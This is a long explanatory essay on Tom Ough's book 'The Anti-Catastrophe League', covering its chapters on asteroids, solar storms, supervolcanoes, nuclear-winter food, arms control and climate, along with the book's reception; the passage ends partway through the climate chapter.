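# Tom Ough's "The Anti-Catastrophe League" (2025): structure, argument and cast of characters

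## The book, its author and its premise

*The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025), subtitled *The Pioneers and Visionaries on a Quest to Save the World*, is a work of narrative journalism by the British writer Tom Ough. It profiles people trying to prevent planetary disasters, or to help humanity survive them. These range from asteroid strikes to artificial intelligence (AI) that escapes human control. Mudlark, an imprint of HarperCollins, published the 336-page hardback on 17 July 2025 and the paperback on 16 July 2026. Chapter 8, a history of an Oxford research institute, is free to read in full on the website of the institute's founder, the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Ough has posted short summaries of the other chapters online.

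### Two kinds of risk and two movements

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would do severe harm to people across the world, whether or not humanity survives it. An existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. A nuclear war that killed two billion people would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt within a few centuries. A war that killed everybody, or left the survivors unable ever to rebuild, would be both.

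According to Live Forever Club's *Super-volcanos, Asteroids and Nuclear War* (2025), a summary of Ough's interview with the Levity podcast, he uses "existential" only for events that could wipe out humanity entirely. He gives nuclear war and supervolcanic eruptions as examples of disasters that would wreck civilisation but leave people alive. UnHerd, the British online magazine where Ough is a senior editor, describes the book more loosely as being about humanity's efforts to prevent its own extinction. By Ough's own definition, though, much of the book concerns disasters that some or most people would survive.

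Effective altruism, one of two intellectual movements that recur in the book, uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Its donors fund much of the work that Ough describes. In the eighth chapter, *The Misfit Prodigy*, Ough (2025) dates a crucial moment in the movement's development to 2009, when the philosopher Toby Ord met a graduate student now known as Will MacAskill and the two set up a charity whose members give away a tenth of their earnings.

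Longtermism is the view that protecting and improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Effective altruists first focused on poverty in the developing world, but many adopted longtermism as AI and other technologies advanced. Longtermists consider extinction far worse than a catastrophe that humanity survives, because extinction would also prevent all the generations that might have followed.

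### The premise and the "league"

According to the publisher's description of Ough's book, humanity has "a unique genius for self-imperilment" and now creates its own most pressing dangers, though the ancient ones remain. The publisher adds that humanity is also acquiring a knack for ambitious solutions. Ough made the same case in Visionary's podcast episode *A few ideas on avoiding extinction*, where he argued that human ingenuity is the most powerful tool available, but that people should still keep some water and a torch at home.

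The "league" is Ough's name for the people supplying the ingenuity. It is not a real organisation, and most of its supposed members do not work together. In *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries*, a review for The Spectator, Poole (2025) called the idea a conceit in which everyone who studies these risks belongs to a "global society of superhero boffins". He added that it would be pleasing if they really did share a giant spaceship like the Avengers, Marvel's superhero team. The hosts of the podcast London Futurists made the comparison more warmly, introducing Ough's subjects as real-life superheroes.

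Some members of the league belong to a real network. Anders Sandberg, who discusses supervolcanoes in Chapter 3, reappears in Chapter 8 as one of Bostrom's first recruits at Oxford, and Chapter 11 follows the influence of Bostrom's institute on early AI safety research. Others, such as an arms negotiator or a NASA engineer, are members mainly because Ough includes them.

In Tremlett and Ough's *AMA* (2025), an "ask me anything" session that Ough held for effective altruists on 6 August 2025, he said he had first proposed the title "The Doom Busters", a pun on the 1955 war film *The Dam Busters*. His agent advised him to find a title that did not depend on knowing 1950s cinema. A questioner noticed that the final title echoes *The Anti-Death League*, Kingsley Amis's 1966 novel. Ough said the echo was not deliberate, though he must have seen Amis's title somewhere.

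The first member readers meet is Andy Weber, an American diplomat who tracked down nuclear weapons material that post-Soviet Russia had lost control of. Ough interviews him in the introduction, "Defusing Doomsday", where Ough also explains the two kinds of risk. An early blurb for the book made a larger claim about a man, evidently Weber, who had the task of rounding up all of the USSR's biological and nuclear weapons. Weber is a good opening case for the first half of the premise, since people made the material and then lost it. He fits the second half less well because he relied on a diplomat's detective work, whereas most of the later chapters put forward some kind of invention.

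### The fourteen chapters

The summaries that Ough wrote for the AMA give the following plan.

| No. | Title | Hazard or subject | Main person or project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Double Asteroid Redirection Test | Asteroid impact | NASA's deflection of an asteroid in 2022 |
| 2 | A Raging Star | Solar storms | John Kappenman, who warns of lasting damage to civilisation |
| 3 | Stoppering a Supervolcano | Supervolcanic eruption | Anders Sandberg, on engineering volcanoes |
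| 4 | "We Will Die, But We Will Sink Them All!" | Nuclear weapons | Rose Gottemoeller, US arms negotiator |
| 5 | Feeding the Benighted | Famine in a darkened world | David Denkenberger of ALLFED, a group that plans food supplies for disasters |
| 6 | Tearing off the Hairshirt | Climate change | Casey Handmer's synthetic fuel company; Andrew Song, who practises solar geoengineering |
| 7 | Supercritical | Geothermal power | Quaise, a deep-drilling company |
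| 8 | The Misfit Prodigy | The study of speculative risks | Nick Bostrom and the Future of Humanity Institute |
| 9 | Disease X | Engineered pandemics | Far-UVC light, which kills germs in the air |
| 10 | The West Siberian Hat Factory – and Worse | Biological weapons | Past weapons programmes and diplomacy against pandemics |
| 11 | The Race for Alignment | Making AI pursue the aims its makers intend | Lee Sharkey, Neel Nanda and Buck Shlegeris, researchers |
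| 12 | Poking the Shoggoth | AI governance | 10 Downing Street and the UK's AI Security Institute |
| 13 | Whistleblowers | Whistleblowing | Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the AI 2027 scenario |
| 14 | The Methuselarity | Ageing | Longevity researchers |

The book starts with natural dangers (Chapters 1 to 3), then moves on to nuclear war and the hunger that would follow it (Chapters 4 and 5). The chapter on food is also relevant to the earlier ones, because a big enough eruption or impact would, like a nuclear war, fill the upper atmosphere with matter that blocks sunlight. The cold and failed harvests would be much the same in each case. Writers call such a period a volcanic, asteroid or nuclear winter, depending on the cause.

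Climate and energy come next, in chapters 6 and 7. Ough gives geothermal power its own chapter, even though it is not a hazard, because he thinks it is a promising source of clean, steady electricity.

Chapter 8, on the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), connects the book's earlier chapters to its later ones. FHI was Bostrom's research group at Oxford University from 2005 to 2024, and its staff worked on risks that few other academics took seriously. The next five chapters cover two of those risks, pandemics and AI.

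Ageing comes last. By the definitions above, it is neither a global catastrophic risk nor an existential one, because it kills people one at a time and leaves civilisation intact. Ough includes it as the danger that will eventually kill everyone. According to Live Forever Club's summary of his conversation with the Levity podcast, he described it as the most certain threat any individual faces and one that society struggles to treat as urgent. The conclusion is titled "Existential Hope", and Ough declined to reveal its contents to the forum.

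### Ough's position

Ough studied English at Oxford and became a newspaper journalist. He spent nearly seven years at The Telegraph, where, according to London Futurists, he was a staff feature writer and commissioning editor. He visited FHI as a young reporter in the mid-2010s. His publisher calls him one of the first British journalists to write about the threat of AI, and may be referring to that visit. He also covered similar subjects for Prospect, in articles including "How to save humanity from extinction" and "Can we make AI safe?"

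Ough has also worked on existential risk, and the author's note to his book describes him as "embedded" in the field. He left The Telegraph in 2022 and has worked for an organisation that advises philanthropists on finding and funding solutions to the most severe problems. According to the page for another podcast interview, on We Can Be Weirdos, he also contributed research to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank on innovation policy, and to Blueprint Biosecurity, a non-profit that works on defences against pandemics, the subject of the book's ninth chapter.

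Ough also presents the podcast *Anglofuturism* with Calum Drysdale. UnHerd's *The Case for Anglofuturism* (2025), which announced a public discussion, explained the word as a fusion of national tradition with a drive for rapid technological progress, and credited it to the columnist Aris Roussinos. The podcast's tone is half serious. In *Anglofuturism*, Ough and Drysdale promise Georgian townhouses on the moon and "small modular reactors under every village green".

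In the AMA, Ough called the book a work of journalism rather than activism, apart from some loose talk about the stupidity of not building more nuclear power stations. Yet his summary of Chapter 6 begins by complaining that nuclear power is neglected, so he advocates for it openly. He said he had no particular goals for the book and no clear idea of its audience, although people had told him it was a book for "dads".

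Ough's closeness to the people he profiles is harder to assess. It plainly brought him access, including insider accounts from Downing Street for Chapter 12 and a private resignation letter that a former FHI researcher showed him for Chapter 8. It did not stop him from printing hostile testimony about FHI, or from telling an audience of effective altruists that their movement is "not very good at envisaging futures people actually want to live in". But his choice of subjects, and his confidence that clever people with unusual ideas are the ones to watch, are what one would expect from someone who had worked among them. The book seems fair to describe as journalism, though not as detached journalism.

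### Tone and reception

Ough writes cheerfully about the end of the world. He describes Earth, which asteroids have pelted throughout its history, as "not so much an island paradise as a coconut shy", the fairground stall where people throw balls at coconuts. He likes scenes and eccentric people. In Chapter 8, Bostrom and Sandberg lodge with the reclusive moral philosopher Derek Parfit. A mouse eats the household's food and evades their humane traps until Sandberg accidentally kills it while taking out the rubbish. He buries it behind the Ashmolean Museum.

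Many of the jokes are in the footnotes. Bostrom was born Niklas Boström in Sweden, and Ough writes in a note that "Time and Anglicisation have sanded off his umlaut." Elsewhere Ough quotes "a breathless young newspaper reporter" on the look of the FHI office and identifies the reporter in a one-word footnote, "Me."

Ough gave his reasons for this style in the AMA, when asked how to write about effective altruist ideas for outsiders. He said people like to take in information through stories, particularly about unusual people whose place in the world is at stake. He found the movement's own prose wordy and abstract, and recommended telling a story as one would in the pub, where a speaker has to be brief and keep only the parts people find most interesting. The method suits unfamiliar subjects, but a chapter built on one vivid person can leave a reader knowing that person's case much better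 than the case against it.

Poole called the style "at times misfiringly jokey", citing a laboured description of Hollywood, and thought there were too many chapters on AI. But he found the book entertaining and credited Ough with "vim and colour". His favourite chapter was the one about drilling very deep holes. Another reviewer, whom Ough quoted to the forum without naming, admitted that he was not naturally curious about geothermal energy. The publisher's page for the book quotes the phrase "Consummate and thorough" from The Times.

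Ordinary readers have been lukewarm to friendly. Of the 25 who rated *The Anti-Catastrophe League* on Goodreads, 15 gave it four or five stars and three gave it one or two. The sample is tiny, and the most admiring comment on the book's tone, which praises its "lightness" and curiosity, comes from a reviewer who says Ough is a friend.

The critical comments are more useful because several make similar points. W.S. Luk enjoyed the book but thought Ough was more confident than he was that existing social systems could handle a crisis, and wanted closer scrutiny of each topic. Another reader complained that Ough treats technology as the answer to everything and leaves out better regulation. Mark Milne, by far the angriest, called him a techno-optimist who repeats what entrepreneurs tell him, especially about the climate. Luk preferred the passages on diplomacy to those on technology, and was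 most engaged by the account of Gottemoeller's exhausting negotiations with Russia.

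## Asteroids, solar storms, supervolcanoes and food without sunlight

Ough's first chapter begins in early nineteenth-century France, when it was unfashionable to believe in asteroids, and ends with NASA pushing one into a new orbit in 2022. Readers who think Ough trusts technology too much will find the least to object to in this chapter, because the technology worked.

### Moving an asteroid

Most deaths from a large asteroid strike come after the impact. In an UnHerd essay published on the same day as the book, Ough (2025) explains that the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs was about ten kilometres across, and that most of them died in the asteroid winter that followed, when plants could no longer photosynthesise.

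NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) tested a simple defence by crashing a spacecraft into an asteroid to see how far it moved. The target, Dimorphos, is about 151 metres wide and circles a larger asteroid, Didymos. Neither threatened Earth. BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *A crater as big as a stadium has been spotted* (2026) explains that choosing a pair let astronomers time the small asteroid's short orbits around its companion, instead of looking for a tiny change in a lone asteroid's vast orbit around the Sun.

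DART struck Dimorphos on 26 September 2022 at about 23,000 kilometres an hour. Before the impact, Dimorphos took 11.92 hours to complete an orbit. In *Orbital Period Change of Dimorphos Due to the DART Kinetic Impact* (2023), Thomas, Naidu and Scheirich used telescope and radar observations to show that the impact had shortened this by 33 minutes, give or take one minute. *A change of the rotation period of asteroid (65803) Didymos* (2026) gives a more precise figure of 33.24 minutes. The mission's target was a change of at least 73 seconds.

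If DART had simply buried itself in the asteroid and passed on its momentum, the orbit would have changed by about seven minutes. Flying debris supplied the rest. Rock sprayed back from the surface, and the recoil pushed Dimorphos the other way, much as exhaust pushes a rocket. *The Dynamical State of the Didymos System* (2025) puts the total push at about 3.6 times the momentum of the spacecraft, on an assumed density for the asteroid. The push took 2.7 millimetres a second off the speed of Dimorphos, which dropped into a tighter and quicker orbit. (BBC Sky at Night Magazine attributes the change to Dimorphos having lost mass, but a small moon's own mass has very little effect on the length of its orbit.)

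The European Space Agency's Hera spacecraft reached the pair in November 2026 to inspect the damage. Scientists had disagreed about whether DART had left a crater, changed the asteroid's shape or done neither. Hera's lead scientist, Patrick Michel, told reporters that the answer was "all three at once". According to *First Images Reveal Results of NASA’s Asteroid-Smashing Mission* (Greenwood, 2026), one face of Dimorphos is now a flattened crater the size of a sports stadium, while the boulder fields elsewhere look as they did before. Dimorphos, which used to keep the same side towards Didymos, now tumbles wildly. Hundreds of previously unseen boulders circle the two asteroids and may affect how the mission team manages Hera's closer approach.

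In January 2027 Hera is due to release two small satellites, one of which will help to study the interior of Dimorphos. This matters for planetary defence because most of the push on Dimorphos came from the recoil of the rock it shed, and that recoil depends on what an asteroid is made of. A more solid asteroid might shed less rock and move less.

DART is the clearest success in the book, but a modest one. A change in speed of 2.7 millimetres a second adds up to about 85 kilometres a year, if one ignores the complications of orbital motion, and Earth is nearly 13,000 kilometres wide. Defenders would therefore need to strike years or decades ahead. NASA has shown that it can move an asteroid of a size that might devastate a region. It is still far from stopping one like the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, since a ten-kilometre asteroid of the same density as Dimorphos would have nearly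 300,000 times its mass.

### Solar storms

Chapter 2 covers solar storms, and the experts disagree about whether one would cause a catastrophe at all. A coronal mass ejection is a huge cloud of magnetised gas that the Sun throws into space. When one hits Earth, it disturbs the planet's magnetic field, and the changing field creates a voltage along the ground. The resulting current flows easily through long power lines, entering and leaving through the earthed transformers at either end.

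Transformers handle alternating current, which reverses direction 50 or 60 times a second. A storm current changes so slowly that it behaves like direct current. It magnetises a transformer's iron core beyond what the core can hold, so the transformer heats up and draws power that the grid needs to keep its voltage steady. In March 1989, a storm blacked out Quebec this way for about nine hours.

John Kappenman, an engineer who has studied these currents for decades, expects far worse from a bigger storm. He worries most about permanent damage. Operators can restart a grid within hours or days if its equipment has survived, but a burnt-out high-voltage transformer needs replacing. Each can weigh hundreds of tonnes, manufacturers build them to order, and the factories need electricity too. A workshop report that the US National Academies published in 2008 drew on Kappenman's modelling of a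 severe storm, in which more than 300 large American transformers were at risk and more than 130 million people lost power. The report estimated that full recovery would take four to ten years. Poole, who takes this danger much more seriously than he takes AI, writes that a big enough ejection could bring down grids across a whole hemisphere.

JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, examined Kappenman's worst case in 2011 and was not convinced it was plausible. A year later the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the continent's grids, concluded that the most likely bad outcome was voltage collapse, which would cause a very large blackout but leave most transformers intact.

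The dispute is over how many transformers would burn out, and past storms provide little evidence. The 1989 storm ruined one at a nuclear plant in New Jersey, which shows that the damage Kappenman describes can happen, but not that a storm could ruin 300. The great storm of 1859 was stronger, but there were no power grids then for it to damage. Ough calls Kappenman "a doubted prophet of doom" and describes the risk as disputed, which seems right. His chapter also touches on prepping and electromagnetic pulses, since a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere can drive similar currents through a grid.

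### Taming a supervolcano

A very large eruption causes a volcanic winter mainly by releasing sulphur, which forms fine droplets in the upper atmosphere that reflect sunlight. In his essay, Ough gives the example of Toba, in what is now Indonesia, which erupted about 74,000 years ago. Some researchers have argued that it killed almost every human alive at the time, though he notes that others dispute this.

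Around 2015, researchers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) suggested cooling the supervolcano under Yellowstone National Park to prevent an eruption. The World Economic Forum's *NASA has a plan to prevent the Yellowstone Supervolcano erupting* (2017) describes how engineers would drill into its lower sides from outside the park and pump water through the hot rock at high pressure. The water would return at about 350°C and drive a power station. In IBTimes UK's *Nasa has a $3.5bn plan to avert the catastrophic eruption*, JPL's Brian Wilcox says the plant could supply the surrounding area for tens of thousands of years at about ten cents per kilowatt-hour. The electricity would give each generation a reason to continue a project that might take millennia to make anyone safer.

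Volcanologists are dismissive of the proposal to cool Yellowstone. An employee of the Yellowstone Volcano Observatory told Ough in 2024 that the engineering challenge was "just beyond description" and would involve centuries of dangerous work on a scale no geothermal project has approached. Mike Poland, the scientist in charge of the observatory, called the proposal a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" in Cowboy State Daily's *Why A Far-Fetched NASA Idea To Cool Yellowstone’s Supervolcano Would Never Work* (2024).

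The magma lies at least eight to ten kilometres down, according to Discover's *No, NASA Isn't Going to Drill to Stop Yellowstone from Erupting*. Drillers have gone deeper elsewhere, so the heat is a bigger obstacle than the depth. The US Geological Survey explains in *Can we drill into Yellowstone to stop it from erupting?* that minerals crystallising out of the hot fluids would quickly seal any hole. It adds that drilling would probably have little effect on the magma, which is a more serious objection because better drills would not overcome it.

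Anders Sandberg, the futurist whom Ough interviews for Chapter 3, is more cautious than the JPL researchers. Ough dates his main paper on the subject, *The ethics of volcano geoengineering*, to 2023. In it, Cassidy, Sandberg and Mani consider any deliberate change to a volcano or its eruptions, whether to exploit it or to reduce its danger. They argue that people can already reach a volcano's plumbing. Mike Cassidy, the volcanologist among them, has pointed out that drillers looking for geothermal energy have accidentally hit magma about four times, without much harm. But all three researchers consider the risks too great for anyone to use volcano geoengineering in the near future. They want research now, under strict regulation, because the eventual benefits could be so large.

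One ethical problem is consent. Ough thinks it quite possible that an attempt to avert a huge eruption would set off smaller ones, "affecting people who never agreed to the project". Those people would live near the volcano, while most of the beneficiaries would live far away or in later centuries. Someone who judges actions only by their results might accept this if the expected benefits sufficiently outweighed the harms, but someone who puts precaution first would want proof of safety before any drilling, which nobody knows how to provide. An intervention that only delayed an eruption might also make it bigger, a danger Cassidy accepts.

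Cassidy and colleagues also raise concerns about military uses, and Ough found wartime proposals of this kind. The British MP Reginald Purbrick wanted to bomb Vesuvius into erupting, and President Roosevelt received a similar suggestion about Mount Fuji. The paper cites more encouraging precedents, such as controlling avalanches and diverting lava.

*Interventions may prevent or mollify supervolcanic eruptions* lists 64 possible measures, 49 of them new. One alternative to drilling is to pile soil on top of a volcano or dam water above it. One to 15 years of this work might delay an eruption by a century. David Denkenberger, who co-wrote the paper, nevertheless thinks preparing emergency food is safer and more cost-effective, and would help in many other disasters. Monitoring volcanoes would be a less controversial start. Poole was worried to learn that scientists monitor only 30 per cent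 of the active ones.

### How distant is the danger?

Poole's most serious criticism of the book is that Ough assumes people alive now are relatively safe from huge natural disasters, and that their descendants can do the worrying, because such disasters have happened only once every 10,000 or 100 million years. Poole calls this "an irrational assumption", arguing that no law makes these events follow a regular pattern and that one "could easily happen tomorrow".

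He is right that volcanoes don't erupt on a schedule, but the low estimate doesn't depend on one. If eruptions occur at random, with an average interval of T years, the chance of at least one in the next century is 1 − e^(−100/T), which is almost exactly 100/T when T is large. In his essay, Ough gives an interval of 50,000 to 100,000 years for the most severe eruptions, which implies a chance of between 0.1% and 0.2% per century. The chance of one tomorrow is between one in 37 million and one in 18 million.

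A 0.1% chance per century of a severe eruption still deserves attention. If such an eruption killed a billion people, the risk would amount to an average of a million deaths per century. In the essay, Ough considers an imminent super-eruption a fanciful idea but thinks that eruptions could be a worse threat than climate change in the long term. Both views are consistent with this arithmetic. The low odds don't justify delaying preparation, since nobody will know in advance which century will need it.

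A weaker point in Ough's case is the interval itself. He is close to Rampino, in *Supereruptions as a Threat to Civilizations on Earth-like Planets*, who in 2001 estimated one supereruption about every 50,000 years, twice the rate for asteroids and comets at least a kilometre wide. Newer estimates are higher. Volcanologists grade eruptions on a scale of magnitude, on which each step up means ten times as much erupted material, and a supereruption is roughly magnitude 8 or more. The formula above gives these results:

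| Event | Average interval (years) | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude 7 eruption, from ice cores | 625 | 15% |
| Magnitude 7 eruption, from rocks | 1,200 | 8% |
| Magnitude 8 eruption, from ice cores | 15,000 | 0.7% |
| Magnitude 8 eruption, from rocks | 17,000 | 0.6% |
| Severest eruptions, Ough's interval | 50,000–100,000 | 0.1–0.2% |
| Impact of an object 1 km wide or more, Rampino | about 100,000 | 0.1% |

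Cassidy and Lara Mani, his co-author on the ethics paper, put the chance of an eruption of magnitude 7 or above at about one in six this century. They rely on ice cores, which preserve sulphur from past eruptions. Estimates from rock deposits are about half as high, but erosion has removed some of those deposits. The ice-core figure for magnitude 8 is also uncertain because it is based on only three eruptions.

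The one-in-six chance is of a magnitude 7 eruption, and civilisation survived the last of those, Tambora in 1815. But an eruption's size is a poor guide to its effect on the climate, which depends heavily on how much sulphur it releases. A magnitude 7 eruption in Indonesia in 1257 may have released a similar order of sulphur to Toba while ejecting less than a hundredth of the material. Governments planning for this century have more reason to prepare for another magnitude 7 eruption than for another Toba.

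### Eating in the dark

Nobody can yet stop a large eruption, so Chapter 5 turns to surviving the winter afterwards. A nuclear war could also darken the sky if burning cities sent enough soot into the stratosphere. Jehn (2026) reports in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* that the cooling would begin within weeks and be worst two or three years later. The world stores only about nine months' worth of food.

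Denkenberger, an engineer, founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) to work out what people could eat if a disaster blocked much of the sunlight. *We could feed all eight billion people through a nuclear winter* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) lists some of his answers: mushrooms grown on dead wood, bacteria fed with natural gas, and fish and mussels living on nutrients that well up from the deep ocean. People could also turn wood into sugar, or move hardy crops such as potatoes and sugar beet to places still warm enough to grow them.

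Seaweed may be the most striking candidate. Some species can grow by 10% a day, doubling about once a week, even in the cold and dim light of a nuclear winter. Denkenberger calculates that seaweed could supply 160% of the calories humanity needs in less than a year if people could build farms fast enough. That would be hard, because seaweed farming is now a small industry in most countries.

Ough's chapter also deals with the psychological burden of this work. In 2018 Denkenberger expected that only 10% of people would find enough food in a massive catastrophe of this kind, according to 80,000 Hours. He also believed that nobody needed to starve. He was therefore spending his career trying to prevent billions of possible deaths, in a field that attracts very little money.

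How many famine deaths could be prevented depends on assumptions. One well-known model found that famine could kill more people than the nuclear war itself, but it assumed that international food trade would stop and that people would adapt very little. In *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine*, Rivers, Hinge and colleagues modelled continued trade and rapid adaptation. Jehn writes that under those conditions the world could prevent many, potentially all, of the deaths. Most of that study's team worked for ALLFED, and Jehn wrote his overview with ALLFED's help, so outsiders still need to test the optimistic case.

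Parts of the science are also unsettled. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States expect much milder cooling after a nuclear war, and estimates of how well modern cities would burn range from too poorly to cause a nuclear winter to well enough to guarantee one. A volcanic winter does not depend on burning cities, so emergency food would be worth having even if the sceptics are right. But nobody has calibrated crop models for such weak light, and growth-chamber trials were still unfinished in February 2026.

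Jehn sees no physical barrier to growing enough food. Getting governments to share it would be harder. During the rice crisis of 2007–2008, a far smaller shock, countries restricted exports to protect their own supplies. Researchers have hardly begun to study how trade could survive a nuclear war, and without trade, people in countries that import their food could starve even while seaweed farms elsewhere were thriving.

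## Nuclear weapons, climate, pandemics and ageing

Chapter 4 of Ough's book is about preventing a nuclear war, rather than helping people after one with emergency food. Ough explains how low-budget science led to the most powerful weapons ever made, notes some parallels with AI, and tells the story of the American diplomat Rose Gottemoeller.

### Two officers who held back

The chapter's title, "We Will Die, But We Will Sink Them All!", dates from the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. American forces were trying to make a Soviet submarine, B-59, surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, who was on board, remembered Captain Valentin Savitsky shouting the words in a rage. In Orlov's account, which Mozgovoi (2002) printed in *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots*, Savitsky then consulted two officers, calmed down and surfaced. One of the two was Vasili Arkhipov,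 the submarine brigade's chief of staff.

Arkhipov spoke publicly about the incident only once, at a Moscow conference in 1997. The National Security Archive (2022), a research group in Washington, published his talk in English. He placed the moment of danger later than Orlov did, after B-59 had surfaced. History News Network quotes his description of American planes passing 20 to 30 metres overhead, firing more than 300 cannon shells and blinding the men on the bridge with searchlights. Savitsky lost his nerve, and Arkhipov helped to restrain him.

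Orlov described a consultation, though popular versions of the story often have Arkhipov casting the only vote against firing. On another page, the National Security Archive calls Orlov's claim that Savitsky ordered the crew to assemble the nuclear torpedo "controversial". Arkhipov clearly helped, but it is uncertain how close Savitsky came to firing.

Stanislav Petrov, the other Soviet officer famous for averting a nuclear war, was on duty at an early-warning centre on 26 September 1983 when its computers reported several missiles on their way from the United States. According to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov, who averted possible nuclear war, dies at 77*, he decided that the alarm was false and did not report the missiles to his superiors. The Week's *Stanislav Petrov ‘the man who saved the world’ dies in Russia aged 77* says he reported a system malfunction, which is compatible with the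 BBC's account. He had learned in training that an American first strike would be overwhelming. "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles," he later said. A satellite had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for a launch.

Nobody can say whether a different report from Petrov would have led to war, because his superiors would still have had to decide what to do. But his reasoning worked only because the computers happened to show so few missiles.

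### Rose Gottemoeller and New START

Gottemoeller was a schoolgirl during the missile crisis, but she dates her interest in the Soviet Union to a few years earlier. In the Hoover Institution's *Security Through Cooperation* (2026), an interview about her memoir of the same name, she calls herself a "Sputnik baby". Her father took her into their front yard in Columbus, Ohio, to look at the Soviet satellite, and he admired the science. Many other Americans were alarmed. The federal government began paying for more science and more language teaching, and her high school offered intensive Russian.

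She went on to study Russian at Georgetown University, intending to become a translator or interpreter. She changed her mind when she realised she would never speak like a native and would rather be on the conference floor than in the interpreter's booth. After more than a decade at RAND, a research organisation, she joined President Clinton's National Security Council staff and took notes on his calls with Boris Yeltsin.

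In December 2008 she was finishing a posting in Moscow when she missed a call on her American mobile. She could not play the voicemail on the Russian network. According to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Policy Impact Spotlight*, she rang back from the airport in Washington and found that Hillary Clinton's office wanted to interview her. She thought the interview went badly, but the next day Clinton, soon to be Secretary of State, offered her a post in charge of arms control and put her name forward as chief negotiator of a new treaty with Russia.

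Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed that treaty, New START, on 8 April 2010, after nearly a year of negotiations. It covered strategic weapons, the long-range ones that each country could use against the other's homeland, and set the same limits for both:

- 1,550 deployed warheads
- 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers
- 800 launchers, whether deployed or not

The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* puts the treaty's warhead limit about 30% below the 2,200 allowed by a 2002 treaty. The true reduction was less certain, because New START counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, though a bomber can carry many more. It also left out warheads in storage and shorter-range weapons meant for battlefields.

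New START's clearest improvement on the 2002 treaty was in verification. The two sides exchanged data, notified each other of changes and inspected each other's bases. Gottemoeller (2026) explained the value of this to American senators in *strategic competition in an unconstrained, Post-New START Treaty environment*. A government that knows what its rival has deployed can plan for that instead of spending money to prepare for the worst case. It can also demand an explanation when something looks wrong. New START was the latest in a series of treaties that helped cut the world's stockpile from 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, according to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

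Russia stopped implementing New START in February 2023, which the treaty did not permit, but American surveillance showed that Russia was keeping to the limits. The two countries had already used the treaty's only extension, so it was due to expire on 5 February 2026. Putin offered to observe the limits for one more year. Two days before the deadline, Gottemoeller urged the senators to accept, arguing that Russia could quickly add warheads to its existing missiles and that the United States should not have to deal with that and China's nuclear build-up at once. She did not think a year's delay would hold back American preparations. Critics objected that the treaty ignored Russia's battlefield weapons and its newer, more exotic missiles. She agreed that a future treaty should cover both.

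President Trump rejected Putin's offer and the treaty expired. A week later, as the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* reports, Russia's foreign minister said his country would keep to the limits as long as the United States did, but no inspectors verify Russia's compliance.

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, agreed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has always refused three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the US and Russia.

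Gottemoeller had told the senators in February that China seemed more willing to discuss risks than limits, and she wanted to start with risks, through joint work on monitoring nuclear test sites. By her standard, the Shenzhen promise could be a useful first step. Daryl Kimball is less hopeful in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), because the United States, Russia and China have held such a dialogue with Britain and France since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament. The treaty that diplomats secure in Ough's chapter no longer exists, and in December 2026 the United States had no nuclear negotiations under way with Russia or China.

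### Clean power instead of restraint

The title of Chapter 6, "Tearing off the Hairshirt", refers to the scratchy garment that religious penitents wore to punish themselves. Ough dislikes the idea that people should atone for climate change by consuming less. In his essay for UnHerd, he argues that fossil fuels helped to lift billions of people out of poverty, that deliberately shrinking economies would damage prosperity, and that British voters are losing patience with the net zero target because of high energy costs. He accepts that warming of more than 2°C is almost certain and will bring longer droughts and fiercer storms, but he does not think it could plausibly end humanity.

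Ough would rather have plentiful "clean firm power", meaning low-carbon electricity available whatever the weather. Nuclear power stations already provide it, which is why their neglect annoys him so much. A Goodreads reader complained that Ough promotes nuclear and geothermal power but dismisses solar panels and batteries, despite acknowledging how cheap solar power has become. The criticism is strongest for sunny countries, where batteries only have to store power overnight. The case for firm power is better in Britain, because storing solar power from summer to winter is much harder.

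Solar power is in any case essential to one of the companies in the chapter. Casey Handmer's Terraform Industries makes fuel from air. Its machines use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen, collect carbon dioxide from the air, and combine the hydrogen with the carbon dioxide to make methane, the main component of natural gas:

CO₂ + 4H₂ → CH₄ + 2H₂O

Burning the methane releases only the carbon dioxide that went into it. Much of the electricity's energy is lost in making the methane, so the fuel can compete with ordinary gas only if electricity is extremely cheap, and Handmer is relying on solar panels for that. Mark Milne, another Goodreads reviewer, objects to taking carbon out of the air at all, because he thinks the energy and materials would be better used to feed and house people. This is a serious objection to capturing carbon and burying it, which produces nothing to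 sell, but it is weaker against Terraform, whose customers would get fuel they need.

### Make Sunsets and solar geoengineering

The chapter's most contentious subject is stratospheric aerosol injection, which would cool the planet as sulphur-rich volcanic eruptions do. Andrew Song, whom Ough calls a "renegade" geoengineer, co-founded Make Sunsets, a start-up that does this on a tiny scale for paying customers. The company fills balloons with sulphur dioxide and a lifting gas such as helium. The balloons burst in the stratosphere, where the sulphur dioxide gradually turns into droplets that reflect sunlight.

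In his essay, Ough compares the operation to *Breaking Bad*, a television series about a chemistry teacher who makes illegal drugs, because both involve two men driving a camper van into the wilderness to make something disreputable. One of the founders told him, "We should not be the ones doing this!"

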